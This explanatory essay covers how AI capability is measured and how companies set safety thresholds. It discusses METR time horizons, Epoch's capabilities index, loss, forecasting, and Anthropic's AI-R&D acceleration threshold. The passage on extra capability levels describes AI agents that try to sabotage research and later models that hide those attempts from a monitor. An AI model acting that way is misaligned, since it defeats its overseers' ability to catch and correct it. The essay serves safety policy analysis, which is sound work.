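Suppose that, up to 30 hours, each doubling of the time a task takes a person adds one unit of difficulty. Past that point, each doubling might add only 0.2 units, if a two-month programming project mostly consists of more of the same work as a two-week one. A model with a 30-hour horizon that improved by one unit would then reach 960 hours. If each doubling past 30 hours instead added two units, because long projects need plans that hold together for months, the same improvement would take the model only to 42 hours. A graph of the model's horizon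 would look like an explosion in the first case and a stall in the second, although the improvement was the same.

Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on human time. The rescaled scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly, with a squared correlation of 0.996, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's numbers thus seem to be a good measure of general ability on its tasks, but the conversion of that ability into human hours is less certain.

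The link between hours and difficulty can also fail altogether outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time predicted AI success poorly on video-understanding tasks, and another team's similar result across many kinds of paid work. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps.

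### Errors in the human times

METR's usual calculation treats the time each task takes a human as if it were known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the calculation with that uncertainty included and also uses information from people who failed the tasks.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How much does the doubling time change? | By less than 10% in every version |
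| How much wider do the horizons' intervals become? | 14% |
| What if all human times are wrong by as much as people typically differ? | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3, up or down |
| What if failed human attempts count? | Horizons rise by 28 to 47% |

The doubling time is so stable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor. If all of METR's tasks really took people twice as long, a rise from 4 hours to 8 would become a rise from 8 to 16, which is still one doubling in the same number of months.

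Failures matter because the people who finish a task tend to be the faster ones. If four people try a task, and one succeeds after 6 hours while the others give up after 10, METR's rule gives the task a length of 6 hours, although most people of that skill would need more than 10. This makes horizons too short, whereas the overestimated long tasks in METR's research note make them too long. Both biases could well be present, so it isn't clear that recent horizons are too long overall, even though most of the alternatives METR considered made them shorter.

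METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time. An hour near the top of the scale would then represent more skilled work than an hour near the bottom, so the longest tasks would look too short and progress would be faster than the graph shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

### What it costs to time people for a week

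The obvious answer to most of these problems is to time more people on more long tasks. METR typically uses about four attempts per task. At that rate, 30 tasks of 40 hours each would take 4,800 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work by one person, and 30 tasks of a month each would take about ten years. Failed attempts also cost money, but under METR's rule they don't produce a time.

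Besides money, longer tasks demand more staff time and are harder to make realistic, according to METR staff. Measuring how long humans take on the existing tasks has taken several researcher-years, and the data are still incomplete. One researcher expects the work to grow exponentially as tasks lengthen. Few projects that take more than 16 hours are self-contained. People usually have to ask a colleague something, wait for a decision or change the goal halfway, and a test that removes all of this no longer resembles the job.

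In a long task, as METR uses the term, each step depends on what came before. An example is tracking down a fault in a large system where every repair exposes another problem. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time.

Models may also start to saturate a set of longer tasks before it is finished. METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks in which a model has to reproduce an existing program. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology tools, which Epoch thought would take an engineer weeks. METR staff say that models seem to have partly saturated MirrorCode while its designers were still working on it, and that its tasks were less representative than they had hoped.

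METR is looking for cheaper ways to estimate how long tasks take people. It could train AI judges to estimate these times, checking them against tasks with known times, or it could use records of ordinary work. Either method would provide times for more tasks, but if an AI judge had been trained and checked only on tasks of up to 30 hours, its estimate for a 300-hour task would be a guess, and its accuracy would be hard to check.

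### Tasks that no person completes

An estimate of 300 hours for an ordinary software project has a clear meaning even if no one has done the work, because somebody could do it and test the estimate. For a 20,000-hour project, METR would also have to say whether human time means the calendar time of one person or the total hours of a team. One programmer would need about ten years, during which the tools would change, while a team of 20 might finish in a year but spend much of that time coordinating.

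Some tasks have no human completion time. No person had proved or disproved the two Erdős conjectures that GPT-6 Astra settled, so METR would have no successful human attempts to average. The hours that mathematicians had spent without success are not a substitute. If a thousand people had each worked for a week, the total would be 40,000 hours, but this would not show that one person could have finished in that time, or that the problem was long. A short proof may need an idea that few people would ever have.

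A task like this can still show that one model is stronger than another. With enough models and tasks in common, researchers could estimate its difficulty from the models' results, as Nguyen and Fithian did for METR's tasks. They could even keep calling the result a time horizon and give it in thousands of hours. But past the point where people finish the tasks, a manager couldn't use that number to judge how much work the model could take over, which was the reason for using hours.

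Some METR staff already expect to stop using time horizon as a unit. One of them thinks it plausible that METR will be able to tell whether next year's AI makes people ten times as productive, but not whether the AI's time horizon is longer than, say, 200 hours.

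## Joining many tests into one scale, and measures with no top mark

Hours of human work stop being a useful unit once people can't finish the tasks, but researchers can also build a scale from the models' own test results. However, no single benchmark covers a wide enough range of difficulty. Early language models would score zero on FrontierMath, while recent ones get nearly everything right on the tests that suited earlier models. Many pairs of models from different years have therefore never taken the same test with results that could show which is more capable.

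Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted one scale to 38 benchmarks and 179 models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI, where several of them work, uses the method to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### How the index links tests

The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows from three numbers:

Score = σ(α(C − D))

This is the item response curve applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single task. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the slope, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

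A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that come closest to reproducing all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The missing ones do little harm as long as enough models have taken more than one test. In this invented example, the older and newer models have no test in common:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
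|---|---|---|
| Older | 73% | not taken |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| Newer | not taken | 73% |

Suppose both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test's difficulty is 0. A score of 73% means a model is one unit above a test, 88% means two units above, and 27% means one unit below. The older model is therefore at 1 and the middle model at 2. Since the middle model is one unit below the hard test, that test is at 3, and the newer model, one unit above it, is at 4. The newer model is thus three units ahead of the older one. The formula also predicts that the newer model would score 98% on the easy test and the older model 12% on the hard one, the two scores that were missing.

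The newer model's three-unit lead depends on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, the middle model would be only half a unit below it and the newer model half a unit above. That would put the newer model at 3 and shrink its lead to two units. Finding out which slope is right takes a second linking model. A model that scored 95% on the easy test should score 50% on the hard test if the hard test's slope is 1, and 73% if it is 2.

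### A zero and a unit fixed by convention

Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Halving all the capabilities and difficulties while doubling all the slopes also leaves the predicted scores the same. The data therefore don't determine the zero or the unit, so someone has to choose them.

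Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an early test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81. For the public index, Epoch instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on the first scale equals about 24 points on the index. GPT-5's score is 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the first scale but 15% higher on the index, so it makes no sense to ask how many times as capable GPT-5 is.

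These two models are reference lines, like 6/6. They are the only models from recent years without a margin of error in Epoch AI's table of scores, because Epoch fixed their values in advance. The margins for older models are large. GPT-4's score of 125.8 has a range from 114.6 to 132.7, whereas o3's 146.8 has a range from 143.9 to 148.9. Scores also shift a little whenever Epoch refits the scale to new results. In a later table, o3-pro had dropped from 148.8 to 147.5, although the model had not changed.

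To make the scores easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's time horizons. Capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon, with a squared correlation of 0.85. By that fit, each extra point on the public index corresponds to a time horizon about 17% longer, so four to five points correspond to a doubling. Most of the data come from tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, so two models with the same score could differ widely in biology, and the score is weak evidence of whether a model could help a novice with a weapon.

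The index has no maximum, but it still needs hard benchmarks. Suppose a model's score on a 400-question test rises from 398 to 399. On the assumed curve, that one extra correct answer represents as large an improvement as going from 200 correct answers to 267, but a faulty question or a lucky guess could account for it. By contrast, few models do well on new benchmarks at first, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

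### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The best score on the original scale rose by about 0.55 units a year, or 13 points on the public index. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend's slope to change once, the best fit put the change in April 2024. Progress was 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 afterwards. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the factor of 2 that their rule required for declaring an acceleration. In simulations where progress was steady, the rule wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

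Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter method, fitting several curves to the earlier part of the data and checking how well each predicted the later part. It covered four measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizons, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. All but WeirdML showed strong evidence of faster progress. The curve that predicted best used two lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

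WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training for. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. Epoch concludes that there has been a clear acceleration, but warns that it may be limited to coding and mathematics.

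Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's. Its models had been improving by about 13.6 points a year. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. The estimated speed-up in progress depended on where Anthropic placed the bend in the trend line. The new rate was 1.86 times the old one if the bend was at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it was one model later, at Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed soon after Mythos Preview, was within a point of the old trend.

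### Lewis's argument: the order is sound, the distances are not

Moving the zero or changing the unit would not affect Epoch's factor of 1.95, because both rates would change together. Stretching one part of the scale more than another would change the factor, and Lewis argues that nothing in the data rules this out.

He begins with the two connections between a test score and a capability. A score on a maths test indicates skill at answering that kind of question, which in turn indicates being good at maths. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, even if both connections are loose. But nobody would conclude that the first person is 50% better. That would require both connections to be almost exact, as they are when one runner covers 100 metres in half the time of another and we say the first is twice as fast.

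#### The assumed curve

Because the index uses an S-shaped curve, a rise from 80% to 90% on a benchmark counts for twice as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. The two rises would count equally if scores followed a straight line until they hit 0% or 100%. Ho and colleagues tried such a line and it fitted the data about as well as the S-shaped curve, so Epoch's choice of curve is also a convention.

Lewis considers this a fairly small problem, because most reasonable curves give a similar overall picture. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, but a ranking is a bad measure of the speed of progress. A hundred tiny upgrades released separately over six months would raise the top rank by 100, while the same progress in a single release would raise it by one.

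#### The benchmarks that people choose to write

His more serious objection is that benchmarks change along with the models. People write tests that separate current models, and the index estimates the slopes of those tests from the same scores it uses to rate the models. If models were improving more slowly each year, but new benchmarks covered narrower ranges of ability, small improvements would produce large jumps in score, and a chart of scores could still show steady progress.

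The calculation can distinguish this from real progress only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, though it may be shifted or stretched. Lewis doubts this assumption. If the shapes can differ, the data determine only the order of the models.

The mix of subjects can change as well. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, at about the same time as a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, the areas where reasoning models do best. "General capability" may then have come to mean something closer to reasoning, and models that reason well would have seemed to leap ahead. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep without a statistical adjustment that Epoch applies.

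He thinks something similar happened to METR's measure, which takes its shortest tasks, single software actions, from one collection and its longer tasks from another. Progress on METR's tasks sped up at about the time models finished the first collection and moved on to the second. If he is right, the two measures agree about 2024 because they share a flaw, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears. WeirdML, which is a single test, showed no acceleration.

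Lewis calls this case far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks might really be steeper, and the calculation would then account for that correctly. Older ones might also only look shallow, because most of the models tested on them are bunched near the top. Even so, the distortion would not have to be extreme to explain the whole acceleration. A unit gained after April 2024 would only have to represent about half as much real improvement as a unit gained before.

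#### Epoch's position, and what would settle the matter

According to Lewis, Epoch concedes in its FAQ that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index. But it maintains that equal steps on the index are equal steps in capability, or at least in how impressive models are, and that a change in the trend means a real change in the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues were more cautious, acknowledging that no single number fully describes a model. They noted that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. They kept the single number because it was simple and its results matched experts' impressions of which models were better.

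The scale's distances match people's impressions less well. On the original scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change feel gradual, or that there was too little data on the oldest models. Lewis argues that the distances come from the scale's assumptions, so there was no reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

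Better data could answer some of his objections. Epoch could give one fixed set of tasks, with a similar mix of subjects at every level of difficulty, to models from before and after 2024. A change in the benchmarks could not then explain an acceleration on that set. Epoch would also like more benchmarks that span many generations of models, especially outside coding and mathematics. Results for individual questions would help too. At present, splitting one benchmark in two would double its influence on the index, even though the models would have answered the same questions.

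Researchers could also select tests whose slopes are all the same. One more unit of ability would then multiply a model's odds of answering any question correctly by the same amount, which would make it a real unit. Lewis replies that it would be a real unit of answering test questions, and that inferring capability from it would be as uncertain as before. A full answer would need a theory of capability comparable to the thermodynamic theory of temperature. Vertical scaling, which joins school tests for different ages, has had the same problem for decades, despite far better data.

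Until such a theory exists, Lewis recommends asking narrower questions, such as whether AI is causing more security breaches or what insurers charge to cover them. That advice seems right for anyone deciding about safeguards. The index is good evidence that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, but if a company uses it to judge whether progress has doubled in speed, the result depends on the assumptions.

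### Head-to-head ratings

Chess ratings have no top mark, because a player can always, in principle, beat the current champion. The Elo system predicts the result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time, and one rated 400 points above should win 91%, wherever the two stand on the scale. Each extra point multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. The same formula can rate chatbots if people compare two answers and vote for the one they prefer. As Lewis points out, it is also the item response formula with equal slopes, and a benchmark question can take the place of an opponent.

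If one player wins all 100 games against another, the system can't give a finite estimate of the difference in their ratings, because the best-fitting difference is infinite. The results are good evidence only that the difference is more than about 600 points, since a player with a smaller lead would probably have lost at least once. Opponents of intermediate strength can link the two players' ratings, as the middle model did in the example with two tests, but each of them has to win some games and lose some.

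Draws cause the opposite failure. The best chess programs make so few serious mistakes that they would draw almost every game from the normal starting position, and would end up with nearly equal ratings even if one was better. Tournament organisers therefore start games from positions where one side has an advantage. This separates the programs again, but the new ratings may not measure the same ability, because neither program would have let such a position arise in an ordinary game.

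Lewis also warns against reading winning odds as amounts of skill. A program that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but isn't a thousand times better at writing software. A small, consistent advantage can produce nearly the same record as a huge one, especially in contests where luck plays little part.

Whether a model's rating is relevant to how dangerous it is depends on what the models compete at. Ratings based on votes for the more pleasing answer have almost no connection with danger. Ratings from a contest in which some models attack computer networks and others defend them would be much more relevant, because an attacker with an even chance of breaking in would have a 64% chance if its rating were 100 points higher. Those odds would apply only against defenders like the ones in the contest.

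### Prediction loss

Before a language model learns to answer questions, it goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its developers can then measure how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. They take the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next, reverse the sign and average the results. The average is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better.

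Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the figures. The last column below assumes OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability given to the right next piece |
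|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

A fall of 0.1 in loss means that the model gives the right next piece a probability about 10% higher than before. This unit is well defined and does not depend on benchmark writers. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

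The factor of seven describes how well the models predict a sample of OpenAI's own code, so it doesn't show that they are becoming more capable seven times as fast. Another Zvi Mowshowitz post on Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

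Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, OpenAI's loss hardly changed, while Epoch's index rose by 26 points. Much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a similar comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a flawed basis for a limit.

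Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because each company splits text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well overall, but one company splits it into 1,000 pieces and the other into 800. If the first model's loss is 1.0 per piece, the second's is 1.25. Both companies could divide total loss by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to agree on a text that neither had used in training.

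Loss has no top mark, but it does have a floor. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because nobody can predict every word that someone else will write. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the problems with the measure. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the loss that could be removed. If it were 0.20, the same fall would remove only a seventh.

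Larsen and colleagues add that a company could game the measure. It could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. That model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weak.

Loss is only an indirect guide to danger. Lower loss has been accompanied by stronger abilities, but no formula gives the loss at which a model could break into a hardened network. In Mowshowitz's post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. A company can treat a sudden fall in loss as a reason to test a new model more thoroughly, but it has to rely on those tests to judge whether the model is dangerous.

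### Unsolved problems

Epoch's set of 68 open Erdős conjectures has no answer key, so models can't have memorised the answers and errors in a key can't lower their scores. But once someone publishes a proof for one of the problems, a later model may have read it, so solving that problem again shows little. A model released next year therefore can't take the same test as the five AI systems that Epoch compared.

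Replacing the solved problems doesn't restore the old scale. The easiest conjectures on a list tend to be solved first, so those that remain are harder on average, and a model that solves 3% of them may be considerably stronger than one that solved 3% of the original list. Nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it, and sometimes its difficulty is still unclear afterwards. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the conjecture might be beyond every existing method.

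Each unit is therefore one more solved problem, and the units have no fixed size. Solving such a problem shows that the model went beyond what people had managed, which no score on an old exam can show. This has little direct connection with danger in mathematics, but a very close one in computer security, where an unknown flaw in widely used software is an unsolved problem of the same kind. Such a flaw can also be used as a test only once, since the software's makers should repair it. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks refers to finding and exploiting such flaws, so a model that finds one in a well-protected real system has shown part of the dangerous ability itself.

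### Forecasting contests

There are always new questions about the future whose answers nobody knows yet. The forecasting site Metaculus asks professional forecasters and AI systems, called bots, to give probabilities for the same events, then scores them once the outcomes are known. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the best bots with a team of professionals, using a score where zero would mean that the two did equally well.

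| Season | Bots' average score per question against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, so one more point means putting about 1% more probability on what happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By the summer of 2026, the difference was under 1%. The gap widened before it narrowed, but the questions change every season, so they may account for some of the movement.

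The last result is a statistical tie. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so it is compatible with a lead of 6 points for either side. The result also depends on who is on each team. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the same professionals, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute also found that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled forecasters on its own benchmark. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports this finding. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people.

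The bots' score can keep rising after they overtake the professionals, but it has a limit because some events are unpredictable. If an event's true probability is 70%, a forecaster who says 65% scores only about half a point less on average than one who says 70%. That difference is too small to detect in a contest of this size, where the standard error is 3 points. Strong forecasters may therefore become hard to tell apart long before anyone reaches the limit, and Metaculus would need many more questions to separate them.

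Better forecasts could equally help people plan an attack or prevent one. A high score shows good judgement about events that a model only observes, so it is weak evidence about what the model could do if it acted.

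## What to put above the highest capability threshold

A scale with no top mark can show that a new model is far more capable than the first one to cross a company's highest threshold, but the company still has to decide whether that difference should change anything. OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, although GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest network in about a third of the time. OpenAI could add a level above Critical, keep Critical as the highest level, or judge each model by a safety argument or an estimate of risk.

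### The case for more levels

Safeguards that work just past a threshold may fail further on. Suppose a company uses a monitoring program to catch AI agents that try to sabotage its research, and the monitor catches 99% of attempts by the first model past the threshold. If that model makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10%. The same monitor might catch only 90% of attempts by a later model that hides them better, which would raise the chance to 65%. The company could set a second threshold where it expects the monitor to start failing, and commit to having a better monitor ready by that point, before it has a finished model to sell.

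According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would change as confidence in safety improved and people's own capabilities grew. At each threshold, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. OpenAI argues that the rules should apply to all companies, because one that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

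The first check would test how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not specified the threshold or how a developer would pass, and these are the hardest parts to agree on.

### The case for stopping at the top level

OpenAI already has to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, even if it has no plans to release the model. A higher level could hardly require more. Meteorologists raised the same objection to adding a Category 6 for hurricanes.

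Finer levels would also need tests that could distinguish them, and the highest levels are the first to lack such tests. If a company had seven levels but no test that could separate the sixth from the seventh, its staff would have to choose between them by judgement, even though the resulting number would look like a measurement.

The objection about precision is strong, but the one about the halt is weaker because a halt is temporary, as OpenAI's delay with Astra was. A much more capable successor needs a new check that the safeguards still work, and a company can promise that check without describing a new level. For example, it could retest its safeguards whenever a model scored a fixed number of points above the last one checked. That number would be a convention, but the company wouldn't have to guess which dangerous ability would come next.

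### Safety arguments and limits on risk

A safety case does not need a list of capability levels. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, the documents would be as rigorous as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", partly because AI models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of capability.

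Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described different protections for each stage of a model's life. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and guards against misuse after release. It requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

A safety case has the advantage of covering the model and its safeguards together. OpenAI already writes a report on each, and an internal advisory group reads both to judge the remaining risk. The group can ask whether the safeguards are good enough for a given model, however far past Critical it is.

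A company can write a weak case for a true conclusion. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was low, but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Most readers have neither METR's access nor its test results, so they could not have judged the conclusion separately from the case for it. A threshold is cruder than a written case, but it gives outsiders a simpler question to ask.

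Another possibility is to set a limit on risk itself. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes a proposal by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung to estimate a model's risk from data on the harm it could lead to, and to treat any risk above a set level as intolerable. Such a limit would apply to any model, however capable. It could permit a very capable model with excellent safeguards and forbid a weaker one without them.

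The risk is hard to estimate. Suppose people attempt ten mass attacks a year and a model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. The model then causes an expected 0.01 extra successful attacks a year, or one a century. If each input could be ten times higher or lower, the result could be anywhere from one in 10,000 years to one a year. A traffic authority can count collisions to narrow an estimate like this, but there are no comparable records of catastrophes caused by AI. Bova and colleagues kept to capability thresholds in their own work because the data for a risk limit are hard to get.

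For now, a risk limit is more useful for deciding where to set capability thresholds. Even a rough calculation could show that a company's biology threshold allows a thousand times as much expected harm as its cyber threshold.

### A threshold at twice the old pace

Anthropic set its threshold for dramatically accelerated AI progress on a quantity that has no maximum. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

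The condition about the cause is necessary because progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI, for example, found that the pace nearly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. A rule based only on speed could have come close to being triggered while people were still doing nearly all the research.

#### METR's assessment

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with its employees, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The staff did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The "earlier pace" is the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

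| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's capabilities index, main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 |

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about task difficulty can move the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. This range illustrates Lewis's argument that comparisons of pace depend on such assumptions.

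METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting change seem more likely.

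METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, mainly by helping people do research. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid revealing details that could help other developers speed up. Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledging that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

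#### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below 2 and calling a factor above 2 "plausible". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

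In early November, Anthropic told potential investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's public report that the company had already crossed it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that four days later Anthropic amended its filing to say it had now met the threshold. The company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. According to a document released the day before, its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other where the research is heading.

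Cotra had not taken part in METR's assessment or seen the redacted evidence, and the public figures did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the line. If we treat the 95% interval as a range of probabilities, the chance that the true factor was at least two is roughly 40%.

How much of the speedup AI must cause is also open to interpretation. If AI accounted for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.7. Anthropic would be below the line if AI alone had to double the pace, but close to it if AI only had to be the main reason for a doubling. Cotra's summary of the policy supports the looser reading, because it requires only a plausible connection. The word "expect" also makes the threshold easier to meet. A company at 1.9 whose AI is still improving has good reason to expect two, and it can act before it gets there.

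#### Why two, and what five would mean

A faster pace is dangerous partly because it leaves less time for safety work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry in September to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. At twice the old pace, safety researchers have six months for work they used to have a year to do, and at three times the old pace they have four months. The choice of exactly two is a convention, since nothing special happens at that multiple.

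There are still reasons to put the line near two. A line at 1.5 would often leave the company arguing about ordinary changes of pace, while one at three might come too late. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if the improvements don't speed up further improvements. If the true figure were near two, AI could take over the research completely without progress ever tripling.

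The choice also affects how people read the same evidence. METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes two but excludes three. If the line had been at three, Anthropic could have cited that interval as a sign that it was safely below the line.

Reaching five would take far more than two and a half times as much help from AI as reaching two. Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. The table applies this reasoning to higher speeds and assumes that algorithms originally provided between half and two thirds of the growth in capability.

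| Overall pace | Pace of improvement in algorithms | Speed-up in researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | about 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |
| 5 times | 7 to 9 times | 49 to 81 times |

Even these figures may be too low, because researchers use up the easiest ideas sooner when they work faster. Allowing for that, Cotra guesses that Anthropic needs an about 10-fold labour speed-up to sustain its present pace. In informal polls, the company's staff reported an about 12-fold speed-up in their own work, though METR considers this very loose evidence.

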